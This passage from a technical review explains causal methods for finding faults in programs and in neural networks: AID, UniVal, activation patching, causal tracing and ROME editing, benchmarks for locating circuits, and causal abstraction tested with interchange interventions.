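| Network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BuildAndTest | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| HealthTelemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

The table probably overstates AID's savings, because the last column gives the worst case for group testing while the AID column gives actual results. Fariha and colleagues made a fairer comparison on artificial programs, where they measured the worst case for both methods. Group testing needed up to 217 rounds and AID up to 52.

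In Npgsql, which connects applications to a database, AID traced an occasional crash to two threads sharing an index variable. One thread increased the index while the other was reading it, so the second thread read past the end of an array and the application crashed. This matched the explanation from the developer who had reported the problem. Parts of the Microsoft applications had been failing intermittently for months, and their developers, who had not found the exact cause, confirmed AID's explanations.

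AID labels the earliest event on the causal path the root cause, but a person still has to decide what to repair. The Azure Cosmos DB application stored data that expired after one second. Occasionally a task ran slowly, the data expired before it was needed, and the application failed. A developer could speed up the task, keep the data for longer or make the program fetch it again. AID's experiments do not determine which of these the design requires.

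The method also assumes that each failure has a single root cause and always follows the same path from there. It cannot handle overdetermination. In Cheney's division example, overriding either a or y alone does not help, so the method would discard both and identify d as the root cause.

Some overrides also leave the program in an inconsistent state. If a function is supposed to update a salary, forcing it to report success leaves the salary unchanged. Replacing the result of an average-salary lookup with the usual number is safe, because the lookup changes nothing else. AID relies on developers to indicate which functions it can safely override.

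### Estimating effects without overriding anything

*Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques* (Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski, 2021) presents UniVal, a method that uses recorded runs to estimate the effect of overriding a value. UniVal needs many tests, both passing and failing, but does not have to rerun the program with altered values.

A simple comparison of passing and failing runs can be misleading because of confounding, which occurs when something influences both a suspicious value and the outcome. In one example, the JavaScript compiler Closure should mark the position of an error in a line of code, but it sometimes leaves out the mark because a condition uses "<" instead of "≤". The same condition controls whether a loop runs. The loop is correct, but whether it runs is related to whether the test fails, because the faulty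 condition affects both.

UniVal treats branch decisions as variables and analyses each variable T separately. A statistical model called a random forest learns to predict failure from the value of T and the values that the program used to compute it. Including those values is meant to remove the confounding. UniVal then changes T in the model, leaves the other values as they were, and averages the predictions over all the runs. With Y equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the score is:

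score(T) = the largest difference between E[Y | do(T = t)] and E[Y | do(T = t′)]

for any two values t and t′ that UniVal tries. In the Closure example, UniVal ranked the faulty condition 5th and the loop's condition 18th. When Küçük and colleagues left the faulty condition out of the model for the loop, the loop's condition rose to 14th and overtook the faulty one, which fell to 16th.

The UniVal paper compares UniVal with seven other methods on 800 real defects from Defects4J. The table shows four of the eight methods. Like UniVal, the linear regression method adjusts for confounding, but it uses a simpler statistical model.

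| Method | Defects in the top ten | Average share of statements to examine | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVal | 675 | 10% | 56 seconds |
| Linear regression | 606 | 16% | 45 seconds |
| Ochiai | 518 | 17% | 4 seconds |
| Predicate switching | 336 | 38% | 660 seconds |

UniVal had the best overall results, but every method searched only the classes (units of Java code) already known to contain the defect. The figures are therefore much higher than they would be for a search of the whole program. Predicate switching was the only method compared that overrides values, and it can change only branch decisions. The experiment did not include value replacement or AID, so it does not show that estimating effects generally works better than overriding values.

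Without an override, UniVal has to assume that the values used to compute T account for everything that influences both T and the outcome. This is more reasonable for programs than for most subjects of statistical research, because the code shows which values each line uses. UniVal also has to assume that the recorded runs include cases where T varies while those values stay the same. Fariha and colleagues doubt that execution records usually contain enough variety for this, and they give this doubt as a reason to intervene.

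The payment program shows why the second assumption is hard to meet. Its faulty discount step always returns 110 for a subtotal of 100, so no recorded run combines a subtotal of 100 with a discounted price of 90. A statistical model can predict the instalment for that combination only by extrapolating from other orders. An investigator can create the missing run by overriding the discounted price with 90, and observe that the instalment is 30.

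## Overriding activations inside a neural network

An oracle can judge the values in the payment program because each has a name and a known purpose, but the values inside a neural network have neither.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from earlier layers by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total to get its activation. A network is therefore a structural causal model in which the input is exogenous, the activations are endogenous, and the weights determine all the functions. Anyone who has the weights can read any activation, override it and run the remaining layers, which black-box access does not allow.

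An investigator can access the network's activations but still not know what they mean, because training set the weights and no person decided what each activation should stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label afterwards. Nothing specifies what an activation should be in a given run either, so an oracle can judge only the final output.

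Most of the research concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and the layer updates it by adding two contributions:

new state = old state + attention + MLP

Attention consists of several parts, called heads, that bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from the last token's final state.

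### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two runs of the same network, much as Zeller's delta debugging compares two runs of a program:

1. In the clean run, the network receives an input that it handles correctly, and the investigator records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives an altered input and gives a different output.
3. The investigator repeats the corrupted run, but overrides one activation with its value from the clean run and lets the later layers compute as usual.
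4. The investigator measures how far the output has moved back towards the clean one, and then repeats the process with another activation.

Matching the two runs is easier than in the compiler because a network performs the same steps on every input of the same length.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives an example with a network that classifies sounds. The network correctly identifies a vacuum cleaner in one run and rain in another. Copying the output of the first layer's MLP from the vacuum-cleaner run into the rain run raises the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changes the prediction to "vacuum cleaner". Copying the second or third MLP's output instead also changes the prediction.

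Two quantities describe such results. If y is the output that interests the investigator, such as the probability of the right answer, then:

- total effect = y(clean) − y(corrupted)
- indirect effect of h = y(corrupted, with h := its clean value) − y(corrupted)

The total effect is the difference that changing the input makes to the output. The indirect effect is the part of that difference that a single activation h can restore.

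In this example, a network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, that both copy the input x. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The table shows three possible output units, where r(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Output unit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with clean h1 | Clean run with corrupted h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: h1 + h2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both: r(h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
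| Either: 1 − r(1 − h1 − h2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the "both" network, the output is 1 only if both units are 1. The total effect is 1, but the indirect effect of h1 is 0, because a clean h1 cannot restore the output while h2 is still 0. Copying a corrupted h1 into the clean run gives the opposite impression, because the output falls to 0. In the "either" network, a clean h1 restores the corrupted run's output to 1, but a corrupted h1 doesn't change the clean run's output.

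Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the output, while copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the output needs the clean value. The two tests agree for the "sum" network, but using only one test can miss h1 entirely in one of the other networks. In the sound classifier, any one of the first three MLPs was enough to change the prediction, but this doesn't show whether the vacuum-cleaner prediction needs any particular one of them.

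### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought these measures from statistics to language models. Statisticians might use them to estimate how much of a drug's effect comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin patients take for the headaches it causes.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in OpenAI's early GPT-2 language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. They found a component's indirect effect by keeping the nurse sentence but giving the component the value it had in the man sentence.

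They tested individual units with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In the smallest standard GPT-2, overriding ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as overriding all of them. Most of these ten were in the middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect when overridden.

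The heads behaved much like the "sum" network, with separate effects that added up to within about 11% of their joint effect in every model. But in the same small model, the separate effects of the individual units added up to only 4.0, while overriding all the units together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that the units amplify one another.

Part of this gap may come from measuring effects as proportions. A thousand changes that each raise a ratio by 0.4% also add up to 4.0, but together they multiply the ratio by about 54, even if none of them influences the others. But Vig and colleagues report similar results with other measures, and in the larger models the separate effects added up to even less.

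Later researchers used the method more than the findings about gender. Two other models that predict the next word showed patterns in their attention heads similar to GPT-2's, but models that fill in missing words matched GPT-2 less well.

### Tracing how a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "Space Needle", at the start of the computation. They then restored values from the clean run one place at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing.

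Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states near the end of the computation also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the last of them determines the model's answer.

Meng and colleagues separated the contributions of attention and MLPs to a state by restoring the outputs of one or the other in several neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They then restored a clean state in a low layer but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The clean state lost its effect, so it must have worked through the MLPs. From these results, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject,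 and that attention in higher layers carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

They tested this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats one layer's MLP as a table that returns a stored vector v when it receives a key k. It finds a new vector v* that would make the model give a chosen answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. It then changes the MLP's weight matrix W so that

W k* = v*

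where k* is the key for the subject, and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. A good edit should also work for rephrased prompts and leave similar subjects alone. On a combined score for these aims, ROME reached 89.2 out of 100, and the best rival reached 66.9. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

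Later work has found the same general region. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports the same site in models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, although the effects in these models were weaker and more spread out.

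The more specific claims have held up less well. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many individual facts do not show the division of labour between MLPs and attention. It also finds that ROME's edits often fail when the prompt uses a synonym or states the fact in reverse. The layer where tracing locates a fact can also depend on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three different phrasings.

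### Whether a fact's location shows where to edit it

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, by comparing the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer.

Tracing effects and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were larger, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

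One reason for caution is that nearly all the edits succeeded, so tracing had little variation to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2%. It helped most when they edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise, the task most similar to tracing.

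Hase and colleagues' explanation is that a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Similarly, in the payment program, replacing a correct subtotal with a wrong one could repair the instalment. ROME also searches for a value that produces the desired output, so its success at a layer shows that the layer can control the answer, not that it supplied the original one. Hase and colleagues still think tracing gives information about where a model carries a fact during a run. They object only to using tracing to choose which layer to edit, or using successful edits to confirm tracing results.

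Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened the second objection. Earlier research had identified the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and correcting random heads the same way helped much less. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both sets came close to matching the results of retraining weights throughout the model's attention layers. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone was enough.

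Follow-up studies have found some agreement between tracing and editing. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so they chose layers by testing edits directly. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers and words with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits. These results do not contradict those of Hase and colleagues, because averages over many facts can point to a good region for editing even if the trace for a single fact does not show which layer is best for editing it.

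### Backup components

In the "either" network, the output is overdetermined because h1 and h2 are each enough to produce it. Disabling only one of them has no effect, so an investigator who disables one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Some components in real networks become active only when others fail, an effect known as self-repair or the hydra effect. In a common test, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who introduced this task in 2023, found attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled these heads, other heads took over.

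Two units in successive layers are enough to show how this works:

```
h1 := x
h2 := r(x − h1)
y  := h1 + h2
```

With the clean input x = 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. If we set h1 to 0, h2 rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. This suggests that h1 had no effect, even though h1 alone produced the original output. The case has the same structure as Suzy and Billy's rocks, with h2 in Billy's place, and Halpern's 2015 definition resolves it in the same way. If we hold h2 at its actual value of 0 and then set h1 to 0, the output falls to 0, so h1 is a cause. Meng and colleagues did something similar when they held the MLPs at their corrupted values.

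Copying clean values into the corrupted run also identifies h1. With x = 0 and h1 overridden to 1, h2 stays at 0 and the output is 1. But this test fails when several components must act together, as in the "both" network, so an investigator who doesn't know how the components combine needs to copy in both directions.

Testing components in groups would reveal both kinds of interaction, but there are too many groups to test them all. The 144 heads of the small GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

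### Which methods locate components best

Even testing components one at a time is slow in a large model, because each needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the indirect effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of slopes:

estimated effect of h = (slope of y with respect to h) × (clean h − corrupted h)

Attribution patching treats the network as linear around one of the runs and estimates the effect from the slope there. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 0.5), and h is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean one. The output rises from 0 to 0.5, but the slope at h = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) warns that such errors can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a model works, and proposes a correction that also accounts for curvature.

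A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two runs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods in a benchmark of four tasks: completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

Each method ranks the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, which form a *circuit*, and overrides the rest with their values from a run on a different input. It then calculates:

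faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to the other input, and m(nothing) is the value of m when the benchmark overrides every connection. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. The last column of the table shows how well each method separates a known circuit's connections from the others in a model that the researchers trained to contain that circuit. A perfect result scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

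| Method | Distance, names task, GPT-2 | Distance, names task, Qwen-2.5 | Distance, colours task, Qwen-2.5 | Score on known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

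Exact patching did worse than its approximations in three of the four columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

The "both" network shows how integrated gradients can do better on the second point. As x moves from 0 to 1, the two hidden units rise together. The output stays constant for the first half, then its slope with respect to each unit is 1 for the second half. The average slope is therefore 1/2, so integrated gradients gives each unit half of the total effect of 1. Exact patching into the corrupted run gives each unit an effect of 0.

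Integrated gradients with a varying input had the best average results across the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition held later that year on the same tasks. Two approaches to locating circuits did particularly well, one that averaged the rankings from several methods and one that discarded connections whose effects changed sign between examples. There was no clear winner, because the order depended on the measure.

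Which of two recent methods does better depends on the measure. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which components to keep, while *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions between components. *Slaying the Hydra* compares the two on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. If each combination is scored as one minus the circuit's distance from the full model, JuntaLearner totals 9.1 out of 12 and Matryoshka attribution 1.0. But Matryoshka attribution did better on a measure that gives circuits higher scores the more strongly they favour the right answer, even when they favour it more than the full model does. By one of the study's ways of summarising the results, JuntaLearner also beat exact patching of single components, which gives some support to the view that testing components one at a time misses important interactions.

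To explain an error, resemblance to the full model is the more useful measure, because a circuit that outperforms the model may have left out the components that cause the error. However, Mueller and colleagues focused on tasks that a model gets right at least 75% of the time. In a separate part of the benchmark, on finding particular concepts inside a model, they removed every example that the model answered wrongly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about which method best locates errors. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds that such benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, not whether anyone can explain what those components do.

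### Finding the source of a wrong answer

An investigator who wants to locate an error by patching needs a similar run in which the model succeeds. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) describes such a test for maths problems that a model solves in one version but not another. The investigator copies the activations for a matching phrase from the successful run into the failed one and checks whether the answer improves. Two controls make the result easier to trust. Copying the failed run's own activations back into it should change nothing. Copying activations from a different problem should help less, and if it helps as much, the improvement did not depend on the phrase's content.

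Some studies have traced failures to a fairly narrow part of the model. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines models that take speech as input but make too little use of its intonation and rhythm. In one model, patching had its clearest effect in layer 26, at the position where the model gives its answer. The same patch in the first layer had almost no effect, and patching every position at once could even push the answer in the wrong direction. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines models that fail to combine text with images properly. In models that generate text, it locates the failure in the middle and later layers that connect the two. In models that only compare images with text, it locates the failure in the components that produce the final summary of each.

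Patching does not always locate an error. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched one layer at a time in runs that led to a wrong answer, and found no layer or group of layers that stood out for restoring the right answer. The error may have been spread over several layers that have to change together, which single-layer patches cannot reveal. The study also excluded one model, StableLM-2, because its results pointed to a fault in the patching code. Such faults are easy to miss because a faulty patch still produces an output.

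A patch can succeed even when the patched layer works correctly, because the layer may have received a bad input, as the delivery and tax steps did in the payment program. To tell whether the layer is at fault, an investigator would have to know what it should have received and returned, which requires first working out what its activations represent.

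## When a causal model truly describes the computation

A claim about what an activation represents is a small causal model of the network. If a layer holds a subtotal, for example, replacing that subtotal should change the output accordingly. A causal model can give the right output for every input and still be wrong about the effect of such a replacement.

Cheney faced the same problem with provenance records. Cheney considers a system that runs a program and returns a causal model of that run, with the same variables as the program. The model can agree with the program in three ways:

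| Agreement | Inputs on which the values match | Overrides under which the values match |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | those of the recorded run | none |
| Local | those of the recorded run | all |
| Global | all | all |

One of Cheney's examples is a two-line program, Y := X + 1 and Z := 2Y. In a run with X = 3, Y is 4 and Z is 8. The table compares the program with three causal models that agree with it pointwise on that run.

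| | Z at X = 3 | Z at X = 3 with Y := 10 | Z at X = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Y := 4, Z := 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Y := X + 1, Z := Y + 4 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Y := 4, Z := 2Y | 8 | 20 | 8 |

The first causal model is a table of constants. It has the right values, but Z stays at 8 when we override Y, because nothing connects the two. A log of a program's values has the same limitation. The second model connects Y and Z by the wrong formula, which happens to give 8 in this run. The third agrees with the program locally, under every override of the recorded run, but not globally, because it fixes Y at 4 whatever X is.

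Cheney's other example is (x + y)^u, where the causal model may use only addition and multiplication. For a run with u = 2, the model can add x and y and multiply the sum by itself. For u = 3, it needs one more multiplication. Each model is right for its own u, whatever values we give x and y, but no fixed set of additions and multiplications works for every u. A system can therefore return a locally correct model for each run even if no globally correct model exists.

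Local agreement is enough to locate the fault in a single failed run, because the investigator overrides values only in that run. Global agreement is more demanding, but a model can achieve it and still explain nothing. For example, a model whose only variables are the inputs and the output, and whose only step is "apply f", agrees globally with any program f.

A model of one run may be right about some but not all other runs. Cheney defines the *predictive power* of a system as a relation between inputs. Input u is related to input u′ if the model that the system returns for u agrees with the program at u′ under every override. Agreement is local if every input is related to itself, and global if every input is related to every other.

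Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders above 100 and then adds 10 for delivery. A model recorded for an order of 200 might be price := 0.9 × order and total := price + 10. This model gives the right total only for orders above 100. One system has at least as much predictive power as another if its relation includes every pair in the other's relation. Cheney left open whether there is always a single most powerful system, and whether anyone can derive it from the program's text.

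### Models with fewer variables

Cheney's definitions assume that the causal model and the program have the same variables. That is impractical for a neural network, where one layer may have thousands of activations. A useful explanation replaces them with a few values, such as "the sum so far".

Causal abstraction is a test of whether such a simplification is still correct when someone intervenes. We can override some of the network's activations, let it finish, and translate the resulting activations into the values of the simple model. Or we can translate first and then make the matching override in the simple model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same values:

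simplify(network after an override) = simple model after the matching override

Suppose a network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, and its output is y = h1 + h2. The simple model has one intermediate value, S = h1 + h2, and its output is y = S. Overriding S with 5 could mean setting the units to 2 and 3, or to 4 and 1. Both give an output of 5, so the simplification works. If the network's output were h1 + 2·h2 instead, the first choice would give 8 and the second 6. S would be 5 in both cases, so no formula based on S alone could predict the output.

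### Swapping a partial sum

In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, researchers test a proposed abstraction of a network that correctly adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, S1, keeps the third number separately, and then adds it to S1. They suspect that a hidden unit called L3 holds S1.

For the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the simple model on the first input but replace S1 with its value from the second, the output is 9 + 5 = 14. We then do the same in the network by copying L3 from the second run into the first. This is an *interchange intervention*. It uses the same operation as activation patching, but the simple model predicts the exact output in advance.

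An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, because other contents of L3 would give other results:

| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 9 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The sum of the second and third | 12 |
| The sum of the first and third | 13 |
| The sum of the first and second | 14 |
| The sum of all three | 15 |

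Two of the possibilities give 12, so a single swap cannot always settle the question. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the simple model predicts. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low score, which means it solves the task in some other way.

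The partial sum may also be spread over several units. Suppose the network stores S1 and the third number, w, in two units:

```
h1 = 3·S1 + 4·w
h2 = 4·S1 − 3·w
```

It then computes the output as (7·h1 + h2)/25, which equals S1 + w. The first input gives h1 = 32 and h2 = 1, and the second gives 51 and 18. Copying only h1 from the second run into the first changes the output to 14.32, and copying only h2 changes it to 9.68. To swap only S1, we must work out S1 and w from the two units, replace S1, and convert back. This gives h1 = 47 and h2 = 21, and the output is 14.

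In a real network, nobody knows the right combination of units beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the combination until swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible.

### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to find out how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B computes which month is six months after August. Earlier research had found that the model's activations for the months form a circle, in calendar order. The model might therefore reach February by moving six places around the circle, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February.

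The swaps located the calculation in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the question. Just before this MLP, swapping either the starting month or the number of months gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the result worked instead. A clear circle did not appear at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two numbers.

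Feucht and colleagues then copied values between different kinds of question. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such swaps worked about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary questions about months. Copying the result for six months after August into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14 or 114. The predicted total, or that total plus 100, appeared in over 60% of these cases.

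Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but after the swap they produced different numbers. Both totals would have the same position on a circle of 12 months, so the model must have added first and converted later.

The same swaps also helped locate errors. The model often fails when the answer runs past the end of the year. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the intermediate value into an addition problem still produced the correct total (here, 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

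Only 28 units, about 0.2% of that MLP, did most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while doing the same to all the other units in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units form groups, and each group tracks the remainder when the total is divided by a particular number, such as 2, 5 or 10. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two units that distinguish odd totals from even ones, the model gave more probability to the months next to the right answer.

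The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. It also doesn't explain how the model converts a total into a month, which is where many of the errors occur.

### Which inputs an explanation fits

A score between chance and 100% is hard to interpret, because the explanation could be slightly wrong everywhere, or completely right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They call two inputs consistent if swapping intermediate values between them, in either direction, gives the output the explanation predicts. They then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are consistent, and study what its members have in common.

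In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are simple comparisons that are each true half the time. DAS found a place in the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with a score of 78%. But the consistent inputs were mostly cases where "A and B" was false, which makes the answer the same as C, so the place probably held only C.

The score fits this explanation. If C is true in the run that supplies the value, the swap always gives the predicted answer. If C is false, the swap gives the predicted answer only when the two runs agree on whether "A and B" is true, which happens 62.5% of the time. A place that held only C would therefore score about 81% on average.

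Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the explanation as a separate variable. Repeating the process then led them to A and B individually. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas give the same output for every input.

They also tested two explanations of larger models:

- Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A simple rule that selected those positions raised the score to 90%.
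- In Llama-3.1-8B, a method related to DAS had found activations that were supposed to represent the language of a city. The score was only 14.3%. Swaps among English-speaking cities gave the predicted result about 98% of the time, as did swaps among Spanish-speaking cities, but the method failed for most other pairs. It had found a few separate clusters and no general representation of language.

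The groups show which other inputs an explanation covers, so they serve the same purpose as predictive power does for Cheney's models. However, Li and colleagues discarded every input that the network answered incorrectly, so their results describe only how the networks reach correct answers. The method also requires someone to propose the first explanation, and most explanations in these tests had only one intermediate value.

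### How many swaps are enough

Cheney's local agreement requires the right values under every override, but researchers can only test a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats the score as an estimate with a margin of error. To have at least 95% confidence that the estimate is within ε of the true average, a researcher can run n tests, where

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points, n is 738, but only if the researcher chooses n in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will tend to overestimate the score.

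The paper's own method remains valid however often the researcher checks the results, and it needs fewer tests when they vary little. The paper applies it to a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2, using the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. After 357 tests, the method established that restoring the circuit recovers at least 95% of the normal behaviour on average. A more cautious method that ignores how much the results vary had not established this after 2,000 tests.

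The score also depends heavily on which overrides the researcher tries. In another experiment, several methods reduced a layer from 512 units to 256 in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The scores compare the full and reduced networks after swapping the values of some remaining units between images.

| How the layer was reduced | Score when swapping 10% of units | Score when swapping 50% of units |
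|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Even a random selection looks faithful to the original when the swaps are small, but none of the reduced networks comes close to 0.90 when they are large. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless the researcher says which interventions it covers. The paper also acknowledges that a precise score does not show that the explanation captures the right causal structure.

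### Explanations that fit any network

The most general objection to causal abstraction is that its definition permits any translation between activations and the simple model's variables. DAS allows only linear combinations of activations, such as the one that recovered S1 from two units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, if the translation is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, so passing the test is almost no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

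Two of the assumptions explain why. The first is that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so its activations always identify the input. A sufficiently flexible translation can then work like a lookup table that identifies the input, runs the algorithm on it, and returns the intermediate value. The second is that some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output. When a researcher swaps a value, the translation can set the activations to produce the output the algorithm would give. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the translation performed. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task.

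In practice, the problem arises even when a network cannot solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tried to match untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task about Mary and John. With a flexible translation, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on examples they had not used to train the translation.

They also repeated an earlier experiment with a small network that compares two pairs of objects and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear translations, the algorithm's variables were easier to find in the early layers than in the last one. With flexible translations, this difference disappeared, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of translation.

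One could allow only linear translations, for which the proof does not work. In the experiments on random networks, linear translations did not match the algorithm perfectly, and they came close only after training, as the network learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. A linear test could then miss a variable that the network uses.

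Another reply is to test the translation on a different task. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read totals from ordinary sums, then used the same probes to change the model's answers about months, days and hours. We would not expect a lookup table for sums to work on questions about months. But the changes had to be ten times as strong as the usual activations, which suggests that later layers also rely on other information.

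### Several explanations for one network

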